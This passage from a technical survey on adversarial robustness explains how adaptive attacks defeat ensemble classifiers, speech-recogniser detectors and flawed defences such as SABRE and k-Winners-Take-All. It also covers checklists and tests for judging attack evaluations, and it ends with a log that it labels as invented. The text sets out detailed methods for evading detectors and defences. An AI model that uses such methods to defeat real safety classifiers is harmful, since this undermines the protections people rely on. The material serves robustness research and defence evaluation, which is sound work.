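At $\rho = 0.5$, attacking a hundred models takes only 15% more distortion than attacking three. Large ensembles require much more distortion than small ones only if the gradients are close to perpendicular. As with DRIFT's filters, only opposing gradients can make a joint attack impossible. For example, three equal-length gradients at 120 degrees to one another sum to zero, so no direction helps with all three. Gradients in larger ensembles can't all oppose one another as strongly, because $n$ gradients can't all have pairwise inner products below $-1/(n-1)$. Real networks are not linear, but models trained to recognise the same classes tend to rely on similar features, which makes their gradients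 more alike.

### Transfer between members

An adversarial example made for one model often fools others trained for the same task. This transfer lets an attacker defeat some ensembles without targeting most of their members. In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) proposed an ensemble that seems well placed to prevent it. They trained 72 classifiers for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, each on images altered in one particular way, such as by rotation, blurring or compression.

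Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, tested this design on MNIST. They began with 14 members that used reversible transformations (shifts, flips and rotations). When they ran PGD against one member, the images fooled another member about 60% of the time on average. Images made against the member trained on digits shifted to the top left transferred best, at an average rate of 77%.

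The Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, which both look for very small perturbations, transferred much less. Images made with them on an unmodified classifier fooled the ensemble's members only 8% and 2% of the time, respectively. Both methods stop soon after crossing the decision boundary of the model they attack, so another model with a slightly different boundary is usually unaffected. The PGD perturbations were also more than five times as large as the Carlini-Wagner ones. Low transfer from an attack that minimises distortion on one model is therefore weak evidence that an ensemble is robust.

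Attacking only the top-left member with PGD reduced the ensemble's majority-vote accuracy from 99.7% to 16.7%. Adversarial images made to attack the unmodified classifier, which was not in the ensemble, reduced it to 33.2%.

Liao and colleagues also attacked all the members together. In each round, their attack computes a perturbation for every member that still classifies the image correctly, maps these perturbations back to the original image's orientation and merges them. It stops once it has fooled every member or reached a distortion limit. Averaging the perturbations reduced accuracy under majority voting to 15.3%, slightly lower than with the single-member attack, with at most half the distortion. Keeping the largest change at each pixel instead left accuracy at 90.4%. An evaluator who tried only this second method would have concluded that the ensemble was robust.

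Shifts, flips and right-angle rotations only move pixels, so gradients pass directly back through them. The attacker can therefore average the members' losses and run ordinary PGD on the average, which is simpler than merging finished perturbations.

### Feature squeezing, specialists and combined detectors

In 2017, He and colleagues tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They studied two defences whose parts were meant to complement each other and one combination of unrelated detectors. For each, they compared the distortion needed to beat the combination with that needed to beat something simpler.

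Feature squeezing combines rounding, which removes small changes to many pixels, with a median filter, which removes large changes to a few. The table gives mean L2 distortions. The attack found an adversarial example for every image in each of these tests.

| Dataset | No defence | Rounding alone | 2×2 median filter alone | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (1 bit) | 1.38 | 3.86 | 1.57 | 4.76 |
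| CIFAR-10 (3 bits) | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.205 | 0.601 |

The attack on the combined detector gave equal weight to gradients from the branches that classify the original and filtered images. It left the rounded branch out of the gradient because rounding provides none, but included that branch when computing the detection score. On MNIST, it kept only images that scored below 0.3076, the threshold that had worked best for the detector's designers.

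Adding the filter and the comparison to 1-bit rounding increased the distortion on MNIST by 23%. The designers had not set a threshold for CIFAR-10, but the adversarial images there had a mean score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the originals, and a lower score indicates that an image is less likely to be adversarial.

On CIFAR-10, beating the whole detector took less distortion than beating rounding alone. An adversarial image on which all three branches closely agree will nearly always fool the rounded classifier too, so the attack on rounding must have missed better solutions. That attack ran the optimiser on the network without rounding, checked each intermediate image, and kept any that remained adversarial after rounding. Its distortion of 0.945 is therefore a loose upper limit on what an attacker needs, and the 23% increase on MNIST is a comparison between two upper limits of the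 same kind.

An alternative attack shows how loose such limits can be. It searched directly over rounded images by optimising the probability of each colour level at each pixel. On MNIST with 1 bit, it also succeeded every time, but its mean distortion was 7.49, about twice as high.

The second defence, specialists+1, came from Abbasi and Gagné. It combines one generalist, which classifies all $K$ classes, with $2K$ specialists, for a total of 21 networks on MNIST. For each class, one specialist covers the classes that adversarial examples most often confuse it with, and another covers the remaining classes. The defence returns a class if the generalist and every specialist that can recognise that class all choose it. Otherwise it takes a majority vote, and it can reject an input on which few networks agree.

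He and colleagues aimed for unanimity on a random target $t$:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \sum_{j:\, t \in U_j} \ell(F_j(x'),\, t),$$

where $U_j$ is the set of classes that network $F_j$ can output. Networks that cannot output the target drop out of the sum. Every attack succeeded, so the defence gave its highest possible confidence to every adversarial image. The mean distortion was 2.50, which they describe as 81% higher than for a single classifier. That percentage corresponds to the baseline of 1.38 from the feature-squeezing tests, where the attack appears to have been untargeted. A random target usually takes more distortion than the easiest wrong class, so part of the 81% probably comes from the change of goal. For the 33 images whose random target was a class that theirs was commonly confused with, the mean was 1.86.

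The third test combined three CIFAR-10 detectors that were not designed to work together. Gong and colleagues' detector is a separate classifier trained to tell clean images from adversarial ones. Metzen and colleagues' detector is a similar classifier that takes the activations of the network's inner layers as input. Feinman and colleagues' detector is the kernel density estimate, which rejects images with unusual features. The combination rejects an image if any of the three does, so it also rejects more clean images. If each detector wrongly rejects 5% of clean images, independently of the others, the combination wrongly rejects about 14%.

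To attack all three, He and colleagues took the largest of the three detector logits,

$$D(x) = \max_j D_j(x),$$

and put it into the extra-class construction that Carlini and Wagner had used for single detectors. A negative maximum means that every detector accepts. The mean distortion rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three, an increase of about 60%, and the changes remained imperceptible.

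They suspected that transfer made the attack easier, so they made adversarial examples for each detector separately and tested them on the others.

| Examples made to evade | Evade Gong | Evade Metzen | Evade Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Feinman's detector added very little to the ensemble, since more than 90% of the examples made for either of the other detectors also evaded it. Examples transferred less often between the other two. At most 51% of those made for Metzen's detector could have evaded all three, so the attack relied on its joint objective to succeed on the rest. Transfer explains why the attack needed so little extra distortion, but attacking all the detectors at once can still defeat an ensemble with low transfer.

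### How the combination rule sets the loss

When an ensemble doesn't require unanimity, the attacker's loss function depends on how the defence combines its members' outputs. In a two-class problem, let a member's lead be its logit for the target class minus its logit for the true class. A positive lead means the member outputs the target class.

| Leads of the three members | Mean lead | Mean target probability | Votes for the target |
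|---|---|---|---|
| 6, −1.5, −1.5 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 1.5, 1.5, −6 | −1.0 | 0.55 | 2 |
| 1, 1, −6 | −1.33 | 0.49 | 2 |

Averaging logits lets one very confident member outweigh the other two, so the input in the first row fools only that rule. The input in the second row fools both probability averaging and majority voting, and the input in the third row fools only majority voting.

If the ensemble averages logits, the attacker can apply the margin loss to the mean. The gradient of this loss weights each member equally. In the third row, a third of the weight therefore goes to a member that the attacker would have to move a long way and wouldn't need for a majority vote.

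With averaged probabilities, the weight of member $i$ is proportional to $p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability it gives to the target. In the second row, the weights are 0.149, 0.149 and 0.002, so the attack concentrates on the two members it can easily influence. A member's weight also shrinks as $p_i$ approaches 1, so the attack can then focus on the members it has not yet fooled.

A majority vote of three needs a loss that reaches its best value exactly when two members output the target. Let $\ell_i$ be minus the lead of member $i$, sort the three values from lowest to highest, and minimise

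$$\max(\ell_{(1)},\, 0) + \max(\ell_{(2)},\, 0).$$

For the first row, the two lowest values are −6 and 1.5, so the loss is 1.5 and the attack must continue. For the third row, they are −1 and −1, so the loss is zero and the vote goes to the target. The members with the lowest losses may change during the search, which can make the search alternate between them. With three members, the attacker can avoid this by attacking each of the three possible pairs in turn. With 21 members, a majority takes 11 and there are 352,716 ways to choose them, so the attacker has to work with whichever members currently have the lowest losses.

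If there are more than two classes, an untargeted loss can also fool most members of an ensemble without changing its overall prediction. For example, if five members classify an image of a cat as cat, cat, dog, truck and ship, three are wrong, but cat still has the most votes. A targeted loss avoids splitting the vote by pushing every member towards the same wrong class.

The choice of rule makes little difference to the defender if transfer is strong. When Liao and colleagues attacked only the top-left member of their ensemble, accuracy was 24.1% if the defence picked a random member, 16.7% with a majority vote, 15.4% with averaged probabilities and 10.5% with averaged logits. Averaged logits did worst, as expected when one member is very confidently wrong.

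An attack can succeed even when its loss doesn't match the ensemble's voting rule, as happened with EMPIR, a 2020 defence by Sen and colleagues. EMPIR takes a majority vote of three CIFAR-10 models, one a full-precision network, one with 4-bit weights and 2-bit activations, and one with 2 bits for both. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three models' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy of the result. They knew this loss was inconsistent with the majority vote, because the average can favour a class that only one model chooses, but they wanted to try the simplest attack first. It reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a bound of 0.031. The original evaluation had reported 13.5% accuracy with 40 steps at a bound of 0.1, more than three times as large.

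The mismatch probably did little harm because the models' probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1 by the end of the attack, which makes their average nearly the same as the share of votes. Low precision could have been a larger obstacle, since rounding weights and activations blocks gradients, but the designers' code already contained a BPDA-style approximation.

### Ensemble Diversity and an attack that stopped too early

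Some designers train the members to differ. Ensemble Diversity, a 2019 defence by Pang and colleagues, averages the probabilities of several networks and trains them together on

$$L = \sum_m \mathrm{CE}(f_m(x),\, y) - \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(f(x)) - \beta\, \mathrm{Vol}^2,$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the combined prediction. To compute the volume term, the defence removes the leading class from each member's probability vector, scales the remaining vectors to the same length and measures the volume they span. Minimising the loss makes this volume large, so the members spread their leftover probability over different wrong classes.

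This can help against a weak attack. If a perturbation makes three members each give 0.4 to the true class and 0.6 to a different wrong class, every member is wrong, but the ensemble is right because the average is 0.4 for the true class and 0.2 for each wrong class. The protection disappears if the attacker makes the members agree on one wrong class, and the training loss does not prevent this.

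The defence doesn't mask gradients either, so Tramèr and colleagues expected standard attacks to work and looked for reasons why they had not. The original results were odd in two ways. At a bound of 0.02, the ensemble did better than a leading model trained on adversarial examples, with 30.4% accuracy against 27.8%. PGD also did worse than the basic iterative method, a nearly identical attack that starts from the original image instead of a random point.

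The attacks had used only 10 steps, each a tenth of the distortion bound $\epsilon$, so a pixel could move at most $\epsilon$ in total, but the allowed range is $2\epsilon$ wide. If a random start puts a pixel halfway towards one edge, it can't reach the other. An attack that starts from the original image can reach either edge, which probably explains why it did better.

Tramèr and colleagues kept the defence designers' code and their trained models, used a perturbation bound of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, and changed the attack one step at a time.

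| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel-Bethge attack added | 5% |
| Brendel-Bethge attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 iterations made no difference, so it had converged. The Brendel-Bethge attack still succeeded on the remaining images. It starts from an image that the ensemble already misclassifies, far outside the allowed distortion, and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. The starting images came from 20 steps of PGD at a distortion bound of 0.15.

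The original evaluation included many attacks, but three of the main ones were close variants of PGD with the same settings, so they failed for the same reason. The whole drop from 48% to 10% came from changing the step size and iteration count. The attacker didn't need a new loss, because they could already compute a suitable one from the averaged output.

### Error-correcting codes and numerical failure

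Verma and Swami's 2019 defence makes the networks in an ensemble differ by giving each a different task. Each class gets a binary codeword, and each network predicts one bit of it. The defence returns the class whose codeword is closest to the predicted bits. If cat is 000000 and dog is 111110, flipping two of the first five bits leaves the answer as cat, but flipping three changes it to dog. The attacker therefore needs to fool only some of the networks, and the code determines which ones.

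The designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 0.031 and nearly 40% at a bound of 0.5, and took the fall in accuracy at large bounds as evidence that the defence was not masking gradients. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, because a change of 0.5 is enough to turn any image with values between 0 and 1 uniform grey. No classifier can then do better than chance, which is 10% with ten equally common classes, so an attack that leaves 40% accuracy at that bound is broken.

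The cause was rounding in the code. Each network's output passed through a sigmoid, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The defence then took a logarithm and applied a softmax, and the attack's cross-entropy loss took another logarithm. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of anything above about 17 rounds to exactly 1. Its computed derivative is then zero, so no gradient passes back through it, even if the network's own gradient is useful.

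Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm, and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss. This alone brought accuracy below 20%. They also targeted each of the nine wrong classes, ran five random starts for each, and accepted a success at any of the 100 PGD steps, which brought accuracy below 5%. Removing the unstable operations meant attacking a slightly simplified function, which is legitimate because an adversarial image counts only if it fools the real defence.

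They leave readers to consider a stricter version that rejects any input whose bits don't exactly match a codeword. The attacker would then need every network to give the right bit, and the loss would be a sum of clipped margins over all the networks. This version would be harder to attack but would also reject more clean images.

### Comparing several speech recognisers

A speech system can apply the same idea by sending a recording to several recognisers. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2018) borrows it from software engineering, where independently written programs run side by side because they are unlikely to share a fault. The detector protects DeepSpeech 0.1.0 by comparing that system's transcript with those of up to three others: DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe. It converts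 each transcript into a phonetic code, so that words that sound alike count as similar, then computes a similarity score between 0 and 1 for each comparison and passes the scores to a trained classifier.

With all three auxiliary recognisers, the detector was 99.88% accurate on 2,400 clean and 2,400 adversarial recordings. It was still 99.56% accurate with the two versions of DeepSpeech, which share an architecture. Accuracy fell below 80% when the auxiliary was Kaldi, which made too many mistakes on clean speech. The auxiliaries therefore have to be accurate as well as different.

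All of these adversarial recordings came from static attacks on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 alone. Zeng and colleagues also tried to make recordings that fool two recognisers, but they attacked them one after the other. They started an attack on DeepSpeech from a recording made to fool Kaldi, and the result fooled only DeepSpeech. A similar two-stage attack on the two DeepSpeech versions also failed. In both cases, the second stage optimised only the second recogniser's loss, so it could undo the effect of the first stage.

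A joint attack would minimise both losses together:

$$\text{CTC}_1(x',\, t) + \text{CTC}_2(x',\, t),$$

where the subscripts stand for the two versions of DeepSpeech. Both are open source, so the attacker has gradients for both. Zeng and colleagues didn't report such an attack, so their result leaves open how well even the simplest version of the detector would resist one.

They instead prepared for future attacks by generating synthetic similarity scores. To represent a recording that fools the target model, DeepSpeech 0.1.0, and one auxiliary model, Google, but not the other two auxiliaries, they drew the Google score from clean recordings and the other two scores from ordinary adversarial ones. A detector trained only on real adversarial recordings caught 99.8% of the synthetic cases that fooled one auxiliary, but only 30% to 65% of those that fooled two. Training on synthetic cases that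 fool two auxiliaries raised overall accuracy to 97.2%, with 3.5% false positives.

This improves the classifier that uses the scores, but doesn't measure how much distortion an attacker needs to produce them. It also depends on the attack failing against at least one recogniser. If a recording fools all four, their transcripts agree as they would on clean speech, so no classifier can detect the attack from the scores. The transcripts don't even have to match exactly, because the single-auxiliary detectors accepted similarities above thresholds between 0.82 and 0.88.

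The commercial recognisers are a more serious obstacle because an attacker has no gradients for them. In 2018, Zeng and colleagues called transferable audio attacks an open question, but the zero-query attack of 2024 has produced recordings that transfer to unknown recognisers. A current evaluation of this detector would have to include such recordings as well as the joint attack.

### Gains that remain under attack

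Meng and colleagues, who designed ATHENA, argue that an ensemble's diversity can compensate for the weakness of each member. In tests with attacks made for an undefended model, error rates mostly fell as they added members, and mixed transformations usually did better than many versions of one. For each of nine attacks on MNIST, at least one of their five ensembles had a lower error rate than both adversarial training and randomised smoothing. But a defender has to choose one ensemble before knowing the attack, so the best result of the five overstates what a deployed system would achieve.

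They also tested an attacker with full knowledge of a majority-vote ensemble. The ensemble's error rate was 10 to 20 percentage points lower than the undefended model's, except on the weakest set of adversarial images, where it was no lower. Creating each image took the attacker about five times as long. But the test used the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and takes a single large step. Ensemble Diversity lost most of its apparent robustness when the attack merely took more and larger steps, so this test is weak evidence of how the majority-vote ensemble would fare against a strong joint attack.

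To find out what makes such ensembles robust, Liao and colleagues added members trained on irreversible transformations, such as blurring, compression and added noise, to their 14 reversible ones. Under PGD, ensembles made only of irreversible members kept about 50% accuracy, roughly 10 points more than the reversible ensemble in the same comparison. Adding more members of the same kind hardly helped. They conclude that the limited robustness comes from the transformations rather than the number of models.

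The second half of that conclusion fits the table of gradients above, where extra members add little once their gradients share a direction. The first half rests on a weaker test. Liao and colleagues generated the adversarial images on the unmodified classifier because they considered it impossible to map a perturbation back through an irreversible transformation. But an attack needs only a gradient, not an inverse. Blurring destroys information but has an exact derivative, and the derivative of the identity function is often a good enough substitute for that of compression. The 50% is therefore accuracy under a transfer attack, and an attack on the members themselves could well lower it.

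Adversarial training gives the best evidence for a gain that survives a direct attack. *Strength in Numbers* trains two networks as one model. Each training step runs seven attack steps against their averaged prediction, then updates both networks on the clean and perturbed images. The evaluation used PGD on the averaged prediction, which is already an adaptive attack, for up to 500 steps at a bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

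Without adversarial training, a long enough attack reduced accuracy to nearly 0%, whether the defence used one network or two. After adversarial training, the pair was more robust than a single network widened to have about the same number of parameters. Matching the size matters because adversarial training makes larger networks more robust, so an ensemble could otherwise look better only because it is bigger.

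The paper also describes combining two networks after adversarially training each one separately. It attributes the gain to training the ensemble as a unit, not to combining robust models. This is probably because joint training uses perturbations chosen to work on both networks at every step, as an informed adversary would, while separate training never does. Joint training lowers accuracy on clean images by about 10 points, as adversarial training does for a single network, and each prediction requires running two networks.

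## Deciding whether a failed attack means a robust defence

When an adaptive attack fails on an input, either no adversarial example exists within the distortion bound or the attack missed one. The result looks the same in both cases. If a defence keeps 40% accuracy under the strongest attack anyone has tried, its accuracy against a perfect attacker could be anything from 0% to 40%. Only a proof, like the one behind randomised smoothing, can raise the lower limit.

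In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a negative goal, because the designer has to show that no attack works. Their checklist of common mistakes includes only items that would have exposed the flaw in several broken evaluations. They warn against following it mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences do not. Many of the items compare two attacks, one of which is expected in advance to do better, and if that attack does worse, something is wrong with it.

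### Checks on the attack

An attack without a distortion bound should succeed on every input, because the attacker could replace the input with a natural example of another class. The designers' adaptive attack on the temporal dependency detector failed this check. A very large bound can serve the same purpose. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is below 9, so at that bound an attacker could turn more than half of the digits into real images of other digits. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the bound, increasing the bound until accuracy reaches zero. The curve should never rise, because a larger bound allows every perturbation that a smaller one does.

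An adaptive attack should do at least as well as a static one, since an attacker who knows the defence can always run the static attack. Likewise, PGD with many steps should do at least as well as a single-step attack. The evaluator should compare the attacks input by input, because average success rates can hide failures. If an adaptive attack succeeds on 60 images and a static one on 40, the averages look right, but the adaptive attack may have failed on ten of those 40. Those ten images are the best place to look for a fault in the adaptive attack.

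Adding steps or restarts should eventually stop raising an attack's success rate. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate stays the same. At a bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually converge in 100 to 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that needed a million. They add that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Ensemble Diversity lost most of its apparent robustness when the attack simply took more and larger steps. The number of random draws needs the same test. However, an attack whose gradient is zero also stops improving, so convergence is reassuring only if the other checks pass.

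Attacks that use only the model's scores can only estimate its gradients, so they should not beat attacks that use the gradients directly. If a score-based attack does better, the defence is probably masking its gradients. Random noise within the bound is an even simpler comparison, and the checklist suggests at least 10,000 draws per input.

The attack should succeed easily when the defence is switched off. If it still fails, the cause is a bug in the attack's code or a part of the model that was never meant to provide security. For a randomised defence, the evaluator can fix a single random draw, confirm that the attack works, and then restore the randomness gradually. The evaluator should also test a newly written attack on a defence that others have already broken.

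### Discontinuous activations

The comparison with score-based attacks would have exposed k-Winners-Take-All, a 2020 defence by Xiao and colleagues designed to make gradients useless. It keeps the $k$ largest outputs of each layer and sets the others to zero. If $k = 2$ and a layer outputs 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0, the next layer receives 5.0, 3.1 and 0. If a tiny change to the image then raises the last output to 3.2, the next layer receives 5.0, 0 and 3.2 instead. The gradient describes the slope between such jumps but not the jumps.

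Tramèr and colleagues found that the loss jumped repeatedly when they changed the input by as little as 0.1%. When they ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40, the loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

The designers had tried transfer attacks from an independently trained copy of the network and called these the strongest black-box attacks. They had not tried attacks that query the defended model for its scores or decisions. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can rarely disprove a claimed accuracy below about 50%.

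Tramèr and colleagues' attack estimated the slope over a wider region, using 20,000 random perturbations of the image at each of 100 steps. It reduced accuracy from a claimed 13.1% to 0% on an ordinary network and from 50.0% to 0.16% on an adversarially trained one. The defence had therefore removed the protection that adversarial training normally gives. They say their estimate is based on differences in the loss, which would include the jumps, but their printed formula averages gradients, which would leave them out. Anyone repeating the attack should therefore check the original code.

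### SABRE and a one-line error

Sometimes apparent robustness comes from a mistake in the evaluation code. SABRE, a 2024 defence by Diallo and Patras, filters noise from an input before classifying it. Its designers claimed it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at a bound of 8/255. Carlini (2024) noticed in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that some of their results were impossible. The designers reported about 93% accuracy at a bound of 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey. On a set of spoken commands, reported accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD.

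The filter was differentiable, but the evaluation code wrapped it in BPDA, which replaced its useful gradient with the identity. Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line. Accuracy on MNIST fell below 5% at a perturbation bound of 0.3, and to 0% when he also raised the number of attack steps from 7 to 100. Diallo and Patras then released three more versions of the code.

| Version | Effect on the gradient | Change to the attack | Result |
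|---|---|---|---|
| First | BPDA hid the filter's gradient | BPDA removed | 0% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Second | Faulty rounding reversed it | Identity used for rounding | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 79% on MNIST |
| Third | Rounding to eight levels made it zero | Rounding left out during the attack only | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Fourth | PGD raised accuracy to 100%, cause unknown | Direction of each step reversed | 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |

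In the second version, the code for "differentiable" rounding returned the rounded value minus a small multiple of the input. This made its slope negative almost everywhere, so gradient descent moved away from adversarial examples. The 79% robustness to this attack on MNIST is real, but it came from rounding every pixel to 0 or 1. Rounding alone had done better in 2017, when attacks succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 21% for this version. With pixels rounded to the nearest tenth, the attack always succeeded. The CIFAR-10 result for this version comes from a model Carlini trained himself, because the designers had not supplied one.

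Diallo and Patras replied that by "adaptive" they meant choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each input, and that they had left attacks designed for SABRE to future work. They accepted that adversarial examples must exist at a bound of 0.5, but said an attack won't necessarily find them. That is true, but then the accuracy they measured reflects the weakness of the attacks. They also considered gradient-free attacks outside their threat model. Carlini answers that an attacker who can compute gradients can ignore them and use only the loss.

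### Indicators of attack failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes six automatic tests for detecting some of these faults, with a remedy for each.

| Fault | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | BPDA |
| Unstable loss | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over random draws or nearby points |
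| Discarded success | The final point fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete search | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Attack on the wrong target | The attack fools a stand-in model but not the real defence | Include the missing components |
| Search stuck in a bad region | An attack without a distortion bound fails | Change the loss |

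The first two tests need only a few inputs and come before the full attack, which is pointless to run with a useless gradient. The next three examine the completed attack. If the attack still fails and none of the tests has revealed a fault, the evaluator runs the unbounded attack. Discarded successes were common. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in four popular attack libraries returned the last point even when an earlier one had fooled the model.

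The indicators were tested on defences with known faults. One of these defences compresses images with JPEG, and its designers had attacked only the undefended network. The indicators detected both the missing gradient and the use of the wrong target, and the corrected attack reduced accuracy from 74% to 1%. No indicator was triggered on an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one, where standard PGD works properly.

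The indicators were less conclusive for six newer defences that nobody had broken. On each one, the unbounded attack failed for at least two of the ten inputs tested. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable, but they did not lower the reported accuracies with stronger attacks. The triggered indicators show that the attacks were faulty, but the accuracies may still be about right. An evaluation that triggers no indicators does not prove that a defence is robust either, as Pintor and colleagues acknowledge, because the indicators detect only known faults.

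### Planting an adversarial example

A more direct test is to give the attack a problem that certainly has a solution. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) do this by replacing the last layer of the defended classifier. For each test image, they generate many slightly noisy copies well inside the distortion bound and one or more copies exactly at the bound. They run the copies through the rest of the network and train a new two-class last layer to separate the inner copies from those at the bound. If it separates them perfectly, every copy at the bound is an adversarial example for the original image. The evaluator then runs the original attack on the new classifier, and a competent attack should nearly always find an adversarial example.

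The test also needs to be hard enough. If random noise finds adversarial examples as often as the attack does, a weak attack could pass too. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore try about as many random points as the attack has steps and compare the success rates. They advise starting with the hardest version, where very little of the allowed region counts as adversarial, and making it easier until the attack passes. If the attack never passes, or does no better than noise, its result on the real defence should not be trusted.

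A detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector must accept the planted example. But it may accept almost every input in this artificial problem, so an attack that ignores the detector could pass. The inverted version plants an example that the detector rejects and requires the attack to find a rejected input. An attack that ignores the detector is unlikely to pass both.

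Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences and required a success rate of at least 95%. Eleven of the evaluations failed. Two of the 13 defences had not yet been broken, and the test led to attacks on both. One was a classifier by Sarkar and colleagues, for which the original attack found only 4% of the planted examples. The evaluation code let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack, so the model kept changing. With the statistics fixed and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the attack found every planted example and reduced the real defence's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other was a detector, and its original evaluation had attacked only the classifier. A new attack that also imitated the features of a clean input reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

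The test missed two flawed evaluations. In the first, the attack on the ensemble defence EMPIR pushed each image away from the label the model predicted instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The planted problem can't reveal this flaw, because its classifier always starts with the right answer. In the second, the test was too easy, since random noise succeeded more than 75% of the time. Failing the test is not conclusive either, since four of the stronger attacks that broke these defences also failed it.

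The construction relies on a replaceable output layer, so a detector that compares transcripts would need its own version. The evaluator could try random noise at the distortion bound until the recogniser's transcript changes and the detector still accepts the recording. The evaluator can then give the attack that transcript as its target, knowing that a solution exists. The transcript would probably differ from the original by only a letter or two, so this would be an easy test, but an attack that failed it would need fixing.

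### When a detector's claim is too good

An evaluator can also question a detector's results without running an attack. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector robust at distance $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier equally robust at $\epsilon/2$. Here, a robust detector must label the clean input correctly and either reject or correctly label every input within $\epsilon$ of it.

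The classifier works as follows. Given a perturbed input $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon/2$ of the clean input $x$, it first runs the detector and returns the label if the detector accepts. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for any input that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. At least one exists, because $x$ itself is close enough. Whichever accepted input $x'$ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

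$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon,$$

so a robust detector must have labelled it correctly. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, as a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

A detector's claim is therefore also a claim about classification, where researchers have a much better idea of what is achievable. Tramèr converts published detection rates with a cautious bound:

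$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate} - \text{clean error}.$$

For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported that their CIFAR-10 detector wrongly rejected 20% of clean images and missed 19% of adversarial ones, and that its classifier mislabelled 5% of clean images. These figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an L2 bound of 4. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at a bound of 2.

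| Detector | Bound | Claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghuram and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (L2) | at least 56% | 10% |
| Miller and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (L2) | at least 75% | 30% |
| Feature squeezing, ImageNet | 1.0 (L2) | at least 67% | 54% |
| *The Odds are Odd*, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (L-infinity) | at least 66% | 79% |

The claims made for 12 of the 14 detectors he examined implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. Most of their designers had tested only against fixed attacks. The claim in the last row is plausible but still wrong, since Tramèr and colleagues had already evaded that detector every time. An AUC alone can't be converted in this way, so the check doesn't apply to the AUC of 0.93 reported for the temporal dependency detector.

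The argument makes these claims surprising but does not disprove them. Searching for an accepted input is too slow to be practical with a neural network, and a slow classifier might in principle be more robust than any fast one. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely, because evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power, and his construction needs no extra data. Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem well. A certified classifier had 39% accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

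### An invented evaluation log

In an invented example, a speech detector transcribes each recording and a filtered copy, and rejects the recording if the two transcripts differ by more than a threshold set to give 5% false positives. The filter comes from an audio library that provides no gradients. The evaluator tests 100 recordings with a distortion bound of 200 on a 16-bit scale, and counts an attack as successful if the recogniser outputs the target phrase and the detector accepts the recording.

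| Run | Attack | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Static attack with one CTC term | 4 |
| 2 | Adaptive attack with a CTC term for each transcript and the identity as the filter's gradient, 1,000 steps | 0 |
| 3 | Run 2 without a distortion bound | 0 |
| 4 | Run 3 with the filter switched off | 100 |
| 5 | Run 3 with a corrected gradient | 100 |
| 6 | Run 5 with the bound restored | 52 |
| 7 | Run 6 with 2,000 steps | 71 |
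| 8 | Run 6 with 4,000 steps | 83 |
| 9 | Run 6 with 8,000 steps | 84 |
| 10 | Run 9 with three random starts | 86 |

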